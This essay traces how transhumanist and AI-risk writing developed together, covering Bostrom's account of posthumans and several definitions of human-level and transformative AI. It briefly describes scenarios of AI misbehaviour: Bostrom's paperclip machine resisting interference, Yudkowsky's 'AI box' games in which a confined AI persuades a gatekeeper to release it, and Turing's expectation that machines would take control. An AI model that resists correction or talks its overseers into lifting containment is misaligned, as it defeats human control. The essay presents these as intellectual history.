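# Human-level AI and the posthuman future: how transhumanist and AI-risk writing relate

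## The two literatures and the people they shared

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and bounded intelligence. Its supporters discuss drugs and genetic engineering that could lengthen life or sharpen thought, implants that would connect a brain to a computer, and cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Many also hope for uploading, which means moving a mind from a brain to a computer that emulates the brain's workings. If the idea works at all, the person would no longer need a biological body. *Cosmos-Politanism* (Bell and Taillandier 2024), a history of the movement's political thought, describes its overarching goal as becoming "post-human", which means having far greater capacities than any present human.

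AI-risk writing is about how advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, and how to prevent one. AI safety is the research field that grew from it. Much of the work concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals or values its makers or users intend. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, leave open whether those values belong to a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. The best-known illustration, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, shows how a machine could cause a catastrophe without malice if it had a badly chosen goal and the ability to pursue it. In his example, a machine much cleverer than people has the single goal of making paperclips. It turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, and it resists anyone who tries to interfere, because interference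 would mean fewer paperclips.

Transhumanist writing is about improving people and AI-risk writing is about controlling machines, but some people were involved in both. Bostrom published the paperclip story in 2003, five years after co-founding the World Transhumanist Association, and that kind of overlap was quite common at the time.

### Huxley's word

Transhumanist ideas are older than the name. Bell and Taillandier start their history in Britain after the First World War, with two socialist scientists, the geneticist J.B.S. Haldane and the crystallographer J.D. Bernal. Haldane expected biologists to take control of human evolution and to grow embryos outside the womb. Bernal went further in 1929, imagining people who replaced their organs with machine parts and linked their brains electrically. He thought the Earth might end up as a zoo for unmodified humans, managed so well that they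 would not notice.

Transhumanism got its name from the biologist Julian Huxley, the first head of UNESCO. Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, traced Huxley's use of the word to a private note of 11 February 1951, in which Huxley borrowed "transhuman" from a T.S. Eliot play and proposed "Transhumanism" as a religion for the future. Huxley used the word publicly that April, in lectures in Washington, and brought it to a wider readership in a 1957 essay. Reference works wrongly date the word to 1927 or 1957. The 1927 date probably comes from an older book of his that was republished, revised, in 1957. Dard and Moatti (2016), in *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme*, found an earlier use by the French engineer Jean Coutrot, at a conference in May 1939. Coutrot was a friend of Huxley's brother Aldous, but Dard and Moatti doubt that anyone will ever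 establish whether the word passed between the two circles.

Huxley's idea of transhumanism would surprise many later transhumanists. In his 1957 essay *Transhumanism* (reprinted 2015), he describes it as "man remaining man, but transcending himself", and compares humanity to a man who finds himself managing director of evolution without having applied for the job. He recommends education, less depressing towns, techniques of spiritual development and a population policy that puts quality before quantity (he was a committed eugenicist). He does not discuss computers or thinking machines.

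The later movement took a name and a general ambition from Huxley, but not much of a programme. Even the name reached it indirectly. Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, points out that Robert Ettinger, the physics teacher who launched cryonics, wrote about "transhumanity" in 1972 without mentioning Huxley. When the philosopher Max More printed a glossary of futurist terms in the early 1990s, he credited Huxley with "transhuman" and himself with "transhumanism". Dunér observes that Huxley had invented "transhumanism" but not "transhuman".

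### The computer scientists

While Huxley was writing about evolution, a few people in computing had begun to worry about thinking machines. Alan Turing argued in 1950 that machines might one day think. In 1951 he added that once they did, they would soon surpass us, and that we should therefore expect them to take control.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), published an article in 1960 on the moral consequences of automation. More than fifty years later, the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Allan Dafoe credited him with clearly stating the central problem. According to the wiki *Timeline of AI safety*, they described it as the danger of starting an optimising process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives, when the process may behave unpredictably and starting it may be irreversible.

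I.J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, gave the argument its most influential form in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good called such a machine the last invention humanity need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition people often leave out. In 1970 he hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980, and he proposed an association for the purpose, but nobody set one up.

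None of these arguments rests on a wish to become posthuman. Turing and Wiener were asking what happens to people when their tools become more capable than they are, and someone who thought life extension absurd could ask the same question. Later concern about AI did not depend on contact with transhumanists either. The legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the risks of general AI at some length in a 2004 book, apparently without drawing on transhumanist writers. This counts against any account that treats the fear of advanced AI as just a by-product of transhumanism.

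But the computer scientists lacked followers. Most of their colleagues in early AI research expected to succeed within a few decades but showed little interest in safety. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge brought Good's argument to a new audience in a 1993 essay on the "singularity", the point beyond which he thought superhuman intelligence would make the future unforeseeable. Burden and colleagues note that Vinge relied heavily on Good and listed the physical extinction of the human race among the possible outcomes. Many of Vinge's most enthusiastic readers were transhumanists.

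### The Extropians and their list

In 1988 More and Tom Bell, then students at the University of Southern California, launched a magazine called *Extropy*. They meant the title as the opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. The first issue ran to 50 copies, according to Ben Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed*, and its subjects included life extension, machine intelligence, space exploration and uploading. More and Bell then founded the Extropy Institute, in 1992 according to IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* and in 1990 according to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*.

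The Extropians were libertarians, many of them hostile to government as such, and they spoke openly about their hopes. More was the first person in Europe to sign up for freezing with the American cryonics company Alcor. The Observer (1995) put the group on its cover, and More described extropianism to the paper as a "rational transhumanism" and talked of brain implants and robot bodies. Extropianism was one of several transhumanist schools, and More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, calls it a specific "brand" of transhumanist thinking.

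Artificial intelligence was part of the programme from the start. *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997), a message to members, lists developing AI among the institute's goals, alongside extending life and moving off the planet. The choice of guest speakers reflected this interest. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the keynote at the first conference, in 1994, and told the audience that robots would inevitably supersede human beings. Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research, was the keynote speaker in 1995.

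The e-mail list that the Extropians started in 1991 mattered more to the history of AI risk than the magazine or the conferences. Its archive, *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, holds about 256,000 messages written over 20 years. Bostrom posted there, and so did the economist Robin Hanson, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and a teenager named Eliezer Yudkowsky, all of whom later wrote on AI risk. Peter Thiel, who later became one of the field's first large donors, was also on the list. Members argued about how to make a superhuman machine friendly, and whether a machine that only answered questions could be built safely, years before academic publishers printed either idea. In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's singularity essay. Thirteen replied, Vinge answered them, and the discussion ended on the Extropians' list.

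### Bostrom in both literatures

Bostrom, a Swede born in 1973, had studied philosophy, mathematics and AI before he joined the list in 1995. In 1998, while he was at the London School of Economics, he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. Farman writes that the association came after the Extropy Institute dissolved, but this cannot be right, because the institute's own list of events, in *Support our future*, continues to 2005. The two organizations existed at the same time and differed in politics and manners. Bell and Taillandier report that Bostrom and other members wanted to make transhumanism academically respectable and open it to people who were not libertarians.

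Over the next sixteen years, Bostrom alternated regularly between the two subjects, and it is hard to call either a sideline. He wrote the association's *Transhumanist FAQ* with contributions from more than 50 other people. He published the paper that introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 and the paper with the paperclip example in 2003. In 2004 he co-founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank for liberal-democratic transhumanism, and around that time he also became an adviser to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. He published a history of transhumanist thought in 2005, then co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008 and a book on human enhancement in 2009. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the concern about AI to general readers.

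The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford from 2005 until 2024, also worked on both human enhancement and existential risk. One programme, on the ethics of enhancement, argued for chemical and genetic ways of raising people's physical, cognitive and moral capacities. The institute also became one of the main academic centres for the study of existential risk. Bell and Taillandier see Bostrom's interest in policy as a real break with earlier transhumanists. Max More had rejected the state, whereas Bostrom wanted states to coordinate against dangers that markets would not deal with, including general AI.

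### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky, born in 1979, came to the subject younger and without a university background. At eleven he read a popular book about transhumanist technologies. Later he read a passage by Vinge about intelligences greater than our own and, by his own account, immediately knew that this would be his life's work. At 17, eager for the Singularity to come soon, he wrote the essay "Staring into the Singularity". He thought More's comments in the 1998 discussion of Vinge underestimated how different from people an AI would probably be, and he began drafting a long technical document in response. Its title, "Coding a Transhuman AI", shows how close the two vocabularies were.

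In this period Yudkowsky also started a mailing list called SL4, short for "shock level four". This was the top level of a scale he devised to measure how radical a future a person could contemplate without alarm. The list was for people who already took superhuman intelligence for granted and wanted to discuss what came next. It was in effect a narrower, more AI-centred offshoot of the Extropians' list.

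On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They had first discussed the idea that May at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. They set up the Singularity Institute to build AI, though people now remember it as the first AI-safety organisation. *Timeline of AI safety* records that the purpose declared on its tax forms was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

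No single date marks Yudkowsky's turn from hastening superintelligence to fearing it, though the surviving evidence narrows down when it happened. Burden and colleagues say it is not clear exactly when the institute stopped trying to create or speed up advanced AI.

In June 2001 Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, which argued that the first AI able to rewrite itself would have, at least potentially, almost absolute physical power over the world. He still treated friendliness as a design problem that the builders could solve, and he still meant to be one of them. In March 2002 he ran the first "AI box" experiment, in which he played a confined AI and tried to talk a volunteer gatekeeper into releasing it. The volunteer did, and so did another in July. Two games between acquaintances prove very little about real machines, but they show that Yudkowsky was concerned that locking up a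 superintelligence might not work. He has since said that he considers most of what he wrote before 2002 obsolete.

The institute's conduct changed more slowly. Between 2005 and 2007 Yudkowsky and a few colleagues worked on the mathematics of self-improving systems but published almost none of it, partly because they did not want to speed up AI research before safety research had made comparable progress. The institute kept its stated mission of creating an AI until 2007. The fear can reasonably be dated to around 2001 or 2002, about five years before the institute's official purpose changed to reflect it.

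He remained a transhumanist. In 2004 he proposed that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He called this coherent extrapolated volition. It is an answer to the alignment question of whose values a machine should follow, and it relies on the wishes of improved versions of existing people.

### Where the papers appeared

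The association's periodical, the *Journal of Transhumanism*, was later renamed the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. It published Moravec's estimate of when computer hardware would match the human brain in 1998 and Bostrom's paper on existential risk in 2002. Part of that paper's argument had already appeared in 1999 in the *Transhumanist FAQ*, which was meant to explain the movement to outsiders. As Bell and Taillandier summarise it, a disaster with future AI or nanotechnology, unlike a war or an earthquake, could destroy the species and so leave nobody the chance to learn by trial and error.

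In 2002, someone who wanted to read about the dangers of superhuman AI would mostly have been reading transhumanists, in places they ran. But a paper in a transhumanist journal need not depend on transhumanist premises, and its author may have had few other places to send it. Academic philosophers and computer scientists had a literature on "machine ethics" by then, but it mostly concerned the good behaviour of much weaker systems, and these academics and the transhumanists rarely cited each other.

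This began to change once the subject had a base at Oxford. Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which included a chapter by Yudkowsky on AI. Meanwhile, he built a readership through several hundred blog posts on reasoning and science, first on Overcoming Bias, where Hanson also wrote, and from 2009 on a new site, LessWrong. Many people who later worked on AI safety came to it through these posts, without any involvement with the Extropians.

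### Money and laboratories

People close to the movement funded the field with small sums for its first decade. In February 2006, Peter Thiel gave the Singularity Institute $100,000, which was considered a turning point. He and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, were the main early funders.

The same circle had ties to the new AI companies. Shane Legg, who founded the laboratory DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, had earlier won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian counterpart. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, it set up an AI ethics board, and *Timeline of AI safety* records a belief that Legg, Hassabis, Thiel and Tallinn all had some influence on that decision.

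Around the start of 2013, the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and sold the "Singularity" brand to Singularity University. *Timeline of AI safety* dates the start of the field's separation from transhumanism to that year. This seems right for the labels, and much of the old vocabulary did disappear, but the ideas faded more slowly. In *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, Bostrom still treated the emulation of human brains as one of the possible routes to superhuman intelligence.

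That book came out in the summer of 2014, and within months Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were warning in public about AI. The Future of Life Institute, which had started that spring, brought AI researchers and safety advocates together in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later called the meeting the turning point at which leading academics began to take the risk seriously. An open letter on making AI robust and beneficial came out the same month, with a research agenda attached. Its signers included Russell and Peter Norvig, his co-author on the standard AI textbook, so computer scientists were again taking up Wiener's worry.

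Musk gave $10 million for research grants, a hundred times Thiel's gift nine years earlier, and the Future of Life Institute announced the first awards on 1 July. The foundation Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million in August. Neither donor presented the money as support for transhumanism. In February Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, had written that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". On 11 December 2015 Altman and Musk announced OpenAI, a new laboratory intended to build such intelligence.

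## What transhumanists mean by posthumanity

Transhumanists had mostly hoped to acquire superhuman intelligence themselves, whereas OpenAI's founders hoped to build it in a machine. Transhumanists called a being that had acquired such intelligence a "posthuman". Writers use the word in several incompatible ways, and Bostrom once admitted that it might be better to replace it, but he kept it and defined it carefully.

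### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity. By this he means a "general central capacity greatly exceeding the maximum attainable by any current human being" who has no new technology to help. He lists three such capacities:

- Healthspan is the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive, in mind and body.
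- Cognition covers memory, reasoning and attention, along with special faculties such as understanding music, humour or mathematics.
- Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and other people.

One capacity is enough, so a person of average intelligence and moods who stayed vigorous for centuries would count as posthuman. The definition does not mention flesh, genes or ancestry. It also leaves open whether a posthuman is still human, though Bostrom thought one could be if "human" is understood broadly.

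In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) uses the word differently for whole societies. He describes a "posthuman condition" as a level of technological or economic development that radically changes human life, without requiring any direct change to human nature. For example, a society of ordinary people could qualify because of its enormous population. This is looser than the usual meaning of posthumanity, a civilisation of posthuman beings.

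### The argument for becoming one

Bostrom argues that some possible posthuman lives would be very good, though he grants that others would be wretched. He also argues that becoming posthuman could be very good for most people now alive. He sets aside whether this is feasible, what it would cost, how risky it would be and what it would do to society. Those questions cover most of what worries AI-risk writers, so he argues for becoming posthuman without defending any particular way of doing it.

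The argument starts from small gains that people already want. They buy cars with air bags, see doctors and demand extra pay for dangerous work. One analysis of such choices put the value of a working-age American's life at about $7 million. People drink coffee to think more clearly, and in 2003 the United States spent 5.7% of its GDP on public education. They also meditate, fight their phobias and try to become less hateful.

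Bostrom thinks people who already have a lot of a capacity still want more of it. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% would not give up any of their remaining time in exchange for excellent health, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. If the very old and frail still value more life, younger people who say that 85 years would be plenty may be poor judges of how much life they would want. On cognition, he argues that gifted musicians seem at least as keen to improve as unmusical people. His evidence here is weaker. He calls it anecdotal and concedes that some musicians may be gifted because they were unusually keen to begin with.

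Bostrom's crucial step is to extend the argument beyond the human range. If every increase within that range is worth having, he says, it would be implausible for further increases to lose their value exactly where present human ability ends. This is a reasonable extrapolation, but the patients were thinking about the months or years they had left, not another four centuries. Bostrom acknowledges that further evidence could defeat the argument.

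Emotion fits the pattern least well, because there is no agreed scale for it. Bostrom can only say that a posthuman's emotional character would be much more "excellent" than ours, which assumes some standard of excellence. He makes the good point that children cannot see why adults fuss about romantic love, and that we may similarly fail to understand the importance of feelings our brains cannot produce.

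He also argues from numbers. Far more lives are possible for beings with posthuman capacities than for beings with ours, because they could think more thoughts and hear more kinds of music. He compares us to a tribe in a narrow valley who learn from a sage that plains, lakes and forests stretch to the horizon. It would be odd for them to assume that everything valuable was in the valley. But the larger range of possible lives probably includes terrible ones as well as wonderful ones. This doesn't undermine the claim that some posthuman lives would be very good, though anyone hoping to become posthuman would want to know how to reach one of those.

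### Transhumans and academic posthumanists

A transhuman is someone partway between human and posthuman. Sorgner, in *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?*, says that transhumans already have traits that exceed human capacities. The Iranian-American futurist Fereidoun Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, used a much looser standard. He read the word as short for "transitional human", and the signs he looked for included plastic surgery, in vitro fertilisation and a globetrotting lifestyle. The World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+, objects in *What is Transhumanism?* that it is unclear why a nomad would be any closer to posthumanity than anyone else. It adds that reporters are wrong to think transhumanists claim to be transhuman, because a transhumanist is someone who holds a particular view.

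In universities, "posthumanism" usually refers instead to a body of criticism, strong in literary and cultural theory, that questions the habit of putting the human at the centre of everything. Herbrechter (2026), in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, places it "not after the human, but after humanism". Humanity+ takes almost the opposite position and calls transhumanism an extension of humanism that adds technology to education and culture as a means of improvement.

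Two posthumanist critics, Katherine Hayles and Rosi Braidotti, object to this inheritance. Bell and Taillandier report that both critics see transhumanism as centred on the human, too ready to make universal claims, and tied to a politics of selfish individualism and property. Humanity+ in turn says it is a confusion to think people could become posthuman by thinking about themselves differently, since their brains and bodies would have to change.

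The two groups are mostly answering different questions. A person could agree with Hayles about humanism and still want to live to 500. The charge of human-centredness does partly apply to Bostrom, though. He calls his position a conservative extension of traditional values, and the posthuman he imagines is recognisably a person like us, with more of what we already admire. At 170, it enjoys music, games with friends and charitable work.

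### Who or what brings posthumanity about

Transhumanists also disagree about how the change would happen. *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* (Taillandier, 2021) takes part of its title from an essay Yudkowsky wrote as a teenager. Taillandier studied mainly American writing on cryonics, nanotechnology and artificial superintelligence from the 1960s onwards, and found three conceptions of the posthuman future, which she calls Promethean, spontaneous and scalar. All three combine continuity with radical change, and she traces them to liberal ideas about who makes history.

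In the Promethean conception, individuals make history by remaking themselves. Cryonics suits this conception because a person can sign up to be frozen without waiting for society to change. Max More is probably the clearest example of a Promethean thinker. Bell and Taillandier describe how he drew on Nietzsche and Ayn Rand, called extropianism a politics of individual behaviour, and rejected every natural, moral or religious limit on self-transformation. FM-2030 also placed the revolution in the self and the body, but he thought that technology was creating its own ideologies, which gives the individual less control.

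In the spontaneous conception, posthumanity would emerge from countless inventions and trades without anyone having planned it. The market would drive this process by using knowledge scattered among millions of people, an argument the economist Friedrich Hayek had made against central planning. Eric Drexler, who became known for proposals to build things molecule by molecule, considered the free market the most efficient way to coordinate a society. Taillandier's three types work better for classifying ideas than for classifying people, and Max More also fits this one, because extropians expected rationality to emerge spontaneously once state coercion had ended.

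The scalar conception depends on adding up the interests of many individuals over the long term, and Bostrom fits it best. He doubted that the "invisible hand" would preserve leisure and play if they gave nobody a competitive advantage. He wanted states to subsidise beneficial enhancements and outlaw harmful ones, and he hoped that a superintelligence might eventually help to coordinate everyone's interests. In *The Future of Humanity*, however, he conjectures that if research continues, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology could provide. Deliberate choice would then affect the order in which technologies arrive and how people use them, more than whether people have them.

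*From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, another essay on transhumanist visions, divides them by politics into libertarian, liberal and conservative. Its themes range from revolutionary change to protecting intelligence and civilisation against existential risk, so the fear of catastrophe was part of transhumanist thought as well as a reaction against it.

### Four cases

For Bostrom, a woman still in full vigour at 500 would be posthuman because of her healthspan alone. Mere survival would not be enough, so a 500-year-old who had spent four centuries in bed would not qualify. Bostrom points out that Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122, had declined a good deal by then. Having the capacity is sufficient, so a woman who could have lived to 500 but chose to die at 80 would still have been posthuman. Humanity+ treats long life more as a route to posthumanity, which anyone who kept accumulating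 memories, skills and intelligence would probably reach in the end.

Whether an upload counts as posthuman is less straightforward. In the procedure Bostrom describes, microscopes scan a preserved brain slice by slice. Software then reconstructs the network of neurons from the images and combines it with models of how each type of neuron works. Finally, a powerful computer emulates the whole structure, with memory and personality intact if all has gone well. The resulting mind would not age, could keep backup copies, and might run thousands of times faster than a brain. That is enough for a posthuman capacity, provided that the term "healthspan" can apply to software.

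It is harder to say whether anyone has become posthuman by being uploaded. Farman explains that transhumanists think the mind is fundamentally information, in which case the upload could be the same person in a new medium. If they are wrong, the upload is an accurate copy of someone who died. Even if they are right, a technician could run the same scan on two computers. Both uploads would be posthuman and have the original person's memories, but they could not both be that person.

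A man whose brain implant does most of his thinking has posthuman cognition if he and the implant together are one being, but not if the implant is a tool, like a calculator. Bostrom's definition does not settle which description is right, because it sets a level of capacity without saying what makes a capacity someone's own. Humanity+ takes a broad view and includes neural interfaces, and even wearable computers, among the technologies that could together produce a posthuman. Whether the implant serves the man's aims and draws on his memories, or he merely observes its conclusions, seems more relevant than what he could do with it switched off. Judging him by what he could do without it would also count against someone who depends on a pacemaker.

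The fourth case is a machine that engineers have built from scratch, without starting from a human or a scanned brain. If its general intellectual capacities greatly exceed any human's, it has a posthuman capacity and is therefore a posthuman by Bostrom's definition. Humanity+ also counts completely synthetic artificial intelligences as one kind of posthuman. In an earlier essay, *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom explained the word as "a radically enhanced human", which would exclude the machine.

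However, the machine cannot be an example of what transhumanists offer their readers, which is the chance to become posthuman. Bostrom's second claim is that becoming posthuman could be good for *us*, and it can only be good for someone who exists both before and after the change. No one became the machine. It might be evidence for his first claim, that some posthuman lives are very good, assuming that the machine has a life that can go well or badly for it. A world of such machines with no people in it would meet the definition of posthumanity, but no human would have become posthuman. Some writers would still welcome that world, but they need a different argument from the one Bostrom gives here.

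### Whether the person survives

The promise might also fail for people who enhance themselves. Bell and Taillandier list the philosopher Nicholas Agar among the defenders of human engineering, but in *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) he accepts only moderate enhancement and opposes the radical kind. Someone whose mind moved far beyond the human range might lose touch with the memories, attachments and interests of the person who chose the treatment. The person the treatment was meant to benefit would then no longer exist, and someone else would enjoy the results.

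Bostrom considered a similar problem before either book came out. He imagines Joe Bloggs, an ordinary man who agrees that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than he does. To become Haydn, Bloggs would have to lose his memories, goals and personality, and it is hard to see how that would be good for him. Bostrom replies that enhancement does not have to work like this, since a person can gain new capacities and keep the old ones.

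Bostrom thinks a person's identity is safest if the change to posthumanity is gradual, if she freely chooses each step, and if it adds abilities without taking any away. She should still be able to use her old abilities from time to time. She should also keep her memories, many of her basic desires and many of her relationships, and the change should make sense as part of her life story. Bostrom does not insist on every condition. He says we do not demand as much of migration or religious conversion, and we should not hold technology to a stricter standard.

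The bioethicist Walter Glannon argued that even a 200-year life would be too long, because no one's memories and plans could span it. Bostrom replies that he can think of projects that would take him several hundred years, that old people often remember their early adulthood well, and that better memory is one of the proposed enhancements.

He answers the identity worry mainly by comparing becoming posthuman to growing up. An adult has vastly greater capacities than the infant she once was. If we say she is the same person, we should say the same of someone who becomes posthuman through a change no more profound. If the infant did not survive, on a stricter idea of identity, then losing identity in that sense cannot be so bad, because nobody thinks it a misfortune for a child to grow up.

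The comparison with growing up is weaker than it looks, because an infant has no career, marriage or plans and so loses very little of what Agar wants to protect. The argument also covers only changes no larger than growing up, whereas Humanity+ describes people who yearn to be as far above human genius as humans are above other primates. Changing gradually reduces the difficulty but does not remove it, because a woman might recognise herself from each year to the next and still, after three centuries, have almost nothing in common with the person she was at the start.

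Bostrom partly concedes this. He says that a very long life could be desirable even if we could not remain the same person over several centuries, because it is better to go on developing than to die. That argument is persuasive for healthspan, where the alternative is death, but less so for cognition. Someone who could stay healthy for centuries with her present mind would not have to change it to avoid dying, and she would be putting something at risk if she did.

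The philosopher David Roden (2011) argues that posthumans may not experience themselves as lasting subjects, and so might not be persons in our sense. It would then be difficult to extend Kantian, liberal or virtue ethics to their lives. He presents this only as a possibility, drawing on philosophers of consciousness such as Daniel Dennett and Thomas Metzinger. But Humanity+ itself says posthuman minds might share memories directly and have less definite boundaries than ours. If so, a person deciding whether to become posthuman could not be sure that there would be anyone afterwards to judge whether the change had been good for her.

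## Human-level AI, transformative AI and superintelligence

AI-risk writers can mostly leave aside the question of whether a person survives being enhanced, because they judge a machine by what it can do. They still have to say how much it must do before it matters, and they have set several different thresholds. Some of their terms compare a machine's abilities with a person's, while others depend on what the machine costs to run or how much it changes the world.

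### What each term measures

Human-level AI is the loosest of the three terms. It means a machine that can do what people can do across most intellectual work, but writers differ over which people and which work. Many use it interchangeably with artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which itself has several definitions. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, took one from Wikipedia, which says an AGI could perform "any intellectual task that a human being can". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, require only that it do most economically valuable work at or above human level, across a wide range of domains. A machine that understood contracts but not jokes might meet this definition, but it would not meet Wikipedia's. Language models drafted most of the 2026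 report, which the researchers revised and the think tank RAND published.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, in a survey of experts to mean a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, kept the term but defined it much more strictly, requiring that unaided machines be able to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Their definition requires only that such machines be feasible, not that anyone has adopted them, and it excludes tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They also asked about the full automation of labour, when engineers could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than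 people.

Karnofsky, who was setting priorities for the foundation Open Philanthropy, cared about a machine's effect more than its resemblance to a person. He defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed version, which a system can satisfy in any of three ways:

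- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that people come to see as the main cause of such a transition.
- It could do the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or over half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It is itself the main cause of the transition, as surveillance systems or autonomous weapons might be.

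Open Philanthropy later explained that most people who came across the definition underestimated how large a change it meant, perhaps because they had heard so much about a "fourth industrial revolution". On six measures of human power and well-being, the original industrial revolution changed the world far more than the Black Death or the two world wars. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, prefer "transformative AI" to "human-level AI" but complain that nobody has said what would count as comparable. They suggest that a transformative change must at least be practically irreversible, so that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Electricity passes that test, because removing it now would kill huge numbers of people.

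Superintelligence is the highest of these thresholds. In 2014, Bostrom defined it as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, so a sufficiently enhanced person would count as well as a machine. This definition is much stricter than his definition of a posthuman, which a person still healthy at 500 could meet without exceptional intelligence.

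### A machine that can only do research

Only some of the definitions cover an AI that can do all scientific and engineering research by itself, as well as the best human teams and for less money, but cannot do manual work such as wiring a house or lifting a patient.

| Term | Does the machine qualify? |
|---|---|
| AGI, any intellectual task | Only if it can also teach, negotiate and so on |
| AGI, as Sarma and colleagues define it | Only if most economically valuable work is work it can do |
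| HLMI, as Müller and Bostrom define it | Unclear, because "most professions" is ambiguous |
| HLMI, as Grace and colleagues define it | No, because it cannot do every task |
| Full automation of labour | Not yet, though it might design the missing robots |
| Transformative AI | Probably, if its discoveries change the world enough |
| Superintelligence | No, because it only equals the best people, and only in research |

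Müller and Bostrom later wrote that they should perhaps have specified whether they meant most of the professions that exist or the professions in which most people work. A research machine that could also handle other office work might do well by the first measure but badly by the second.

The entry for transformative AI is the most informative, because this machine could turn out to be the most consequential invention in history and still fail nearly every other test in the table. The choice of term therefore affects what a forecaster watches. Someone worried about runaway research should follow what happens inside AI laboratories, while someone worried about employment also needs to follow jobs such as nursing and electrical work. Sarma and colleagues conclude that differing definitions explain much, but not all, of the disagreement about dates. People with similar training, in the same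 organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

### Why human level became the target

Human level is a vague standard, but it is easier to test than posthumanity because humans already exist. An experimenter can give a person and a machine the same task and compare the results, the time and the cost. Nobody can do this with a posthuman. Checking that someone had a posthuman healthspan would take longer than any researcher's career, and there is no agreed scale for posthuman emotion.

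Surveys and forecasts of human-level AI are also easier because existing people set the standard. AI researchers know what their jobs involve, so they can understand a question about when a machine could do those jobs. Forecasters can also test their predictions on smaller steps along the way. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared a year's predictions with the results on five benchmarks related to AI research and found the median forecast mostly accurate. One year of mostly accurate benchmark forecasts doesn't validate a forecast of human-level AI, but there is no comparable check on a forecast of posthumanity.

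Müller and Bostrom also wanted answers from people who had no sympathy for futurists. They avoided existing terms that would tie their questionnaire to certain groups or opinions, such as "artificial intelligence", "singularity", "artificial general intelligence" and "cognitive system". They also avoided "human-level", because they found the idea elusive and expected it to generate resistance. Instead, they coined a new term and defined it by behaviour. Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association fourteen years earlier, and the questionnaire's wording was an early case of the field's wider withdrawal from transhumanist language.

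The neutral wording had limited effect, because the invitations carried Müller's and Bostrom's names and mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence. Two of the four groups they surveyed had attended conferences that they had organised or hosted. In those groups 65% and 49% replied, compared with 29% of the hundred most-cited AI authors and 10% of a Greek professional association. The groups also differed over uploading. Asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 46% of respondents from the AGI conferences included whole brain emulation, while none of the most-cited authors did.

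Human level is still an awkward standard for real machines, because a single level hides how uneven their abilities are. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, describe leading models as "jagged", meaning that they match experts on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. By the time such a model reaches human level on its weakest tasks, it will be far above human level on its strongest.

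### Good's intelligence explosion

I.J. Good gave another reason to expect machines to go past human level. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could also design better machines. Each successor could repeat the process. In a 1965 passage reprinted in Writing About Our Generation's *An Intelligence Explosion*, Good concluded that human intelligence would be "left far behind".

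Later versions of the argument start from a machine that need not surpass people at everything, because it only has to be good at AI research to improve AI. One defender of the argument, writing in the newsletter Interconnects, starts with AI that fully automates the engineering side of research. The writer estimates that people might need only about five more years to build AI that automates the rest of the research without that AI's help, and they should need less time with it.

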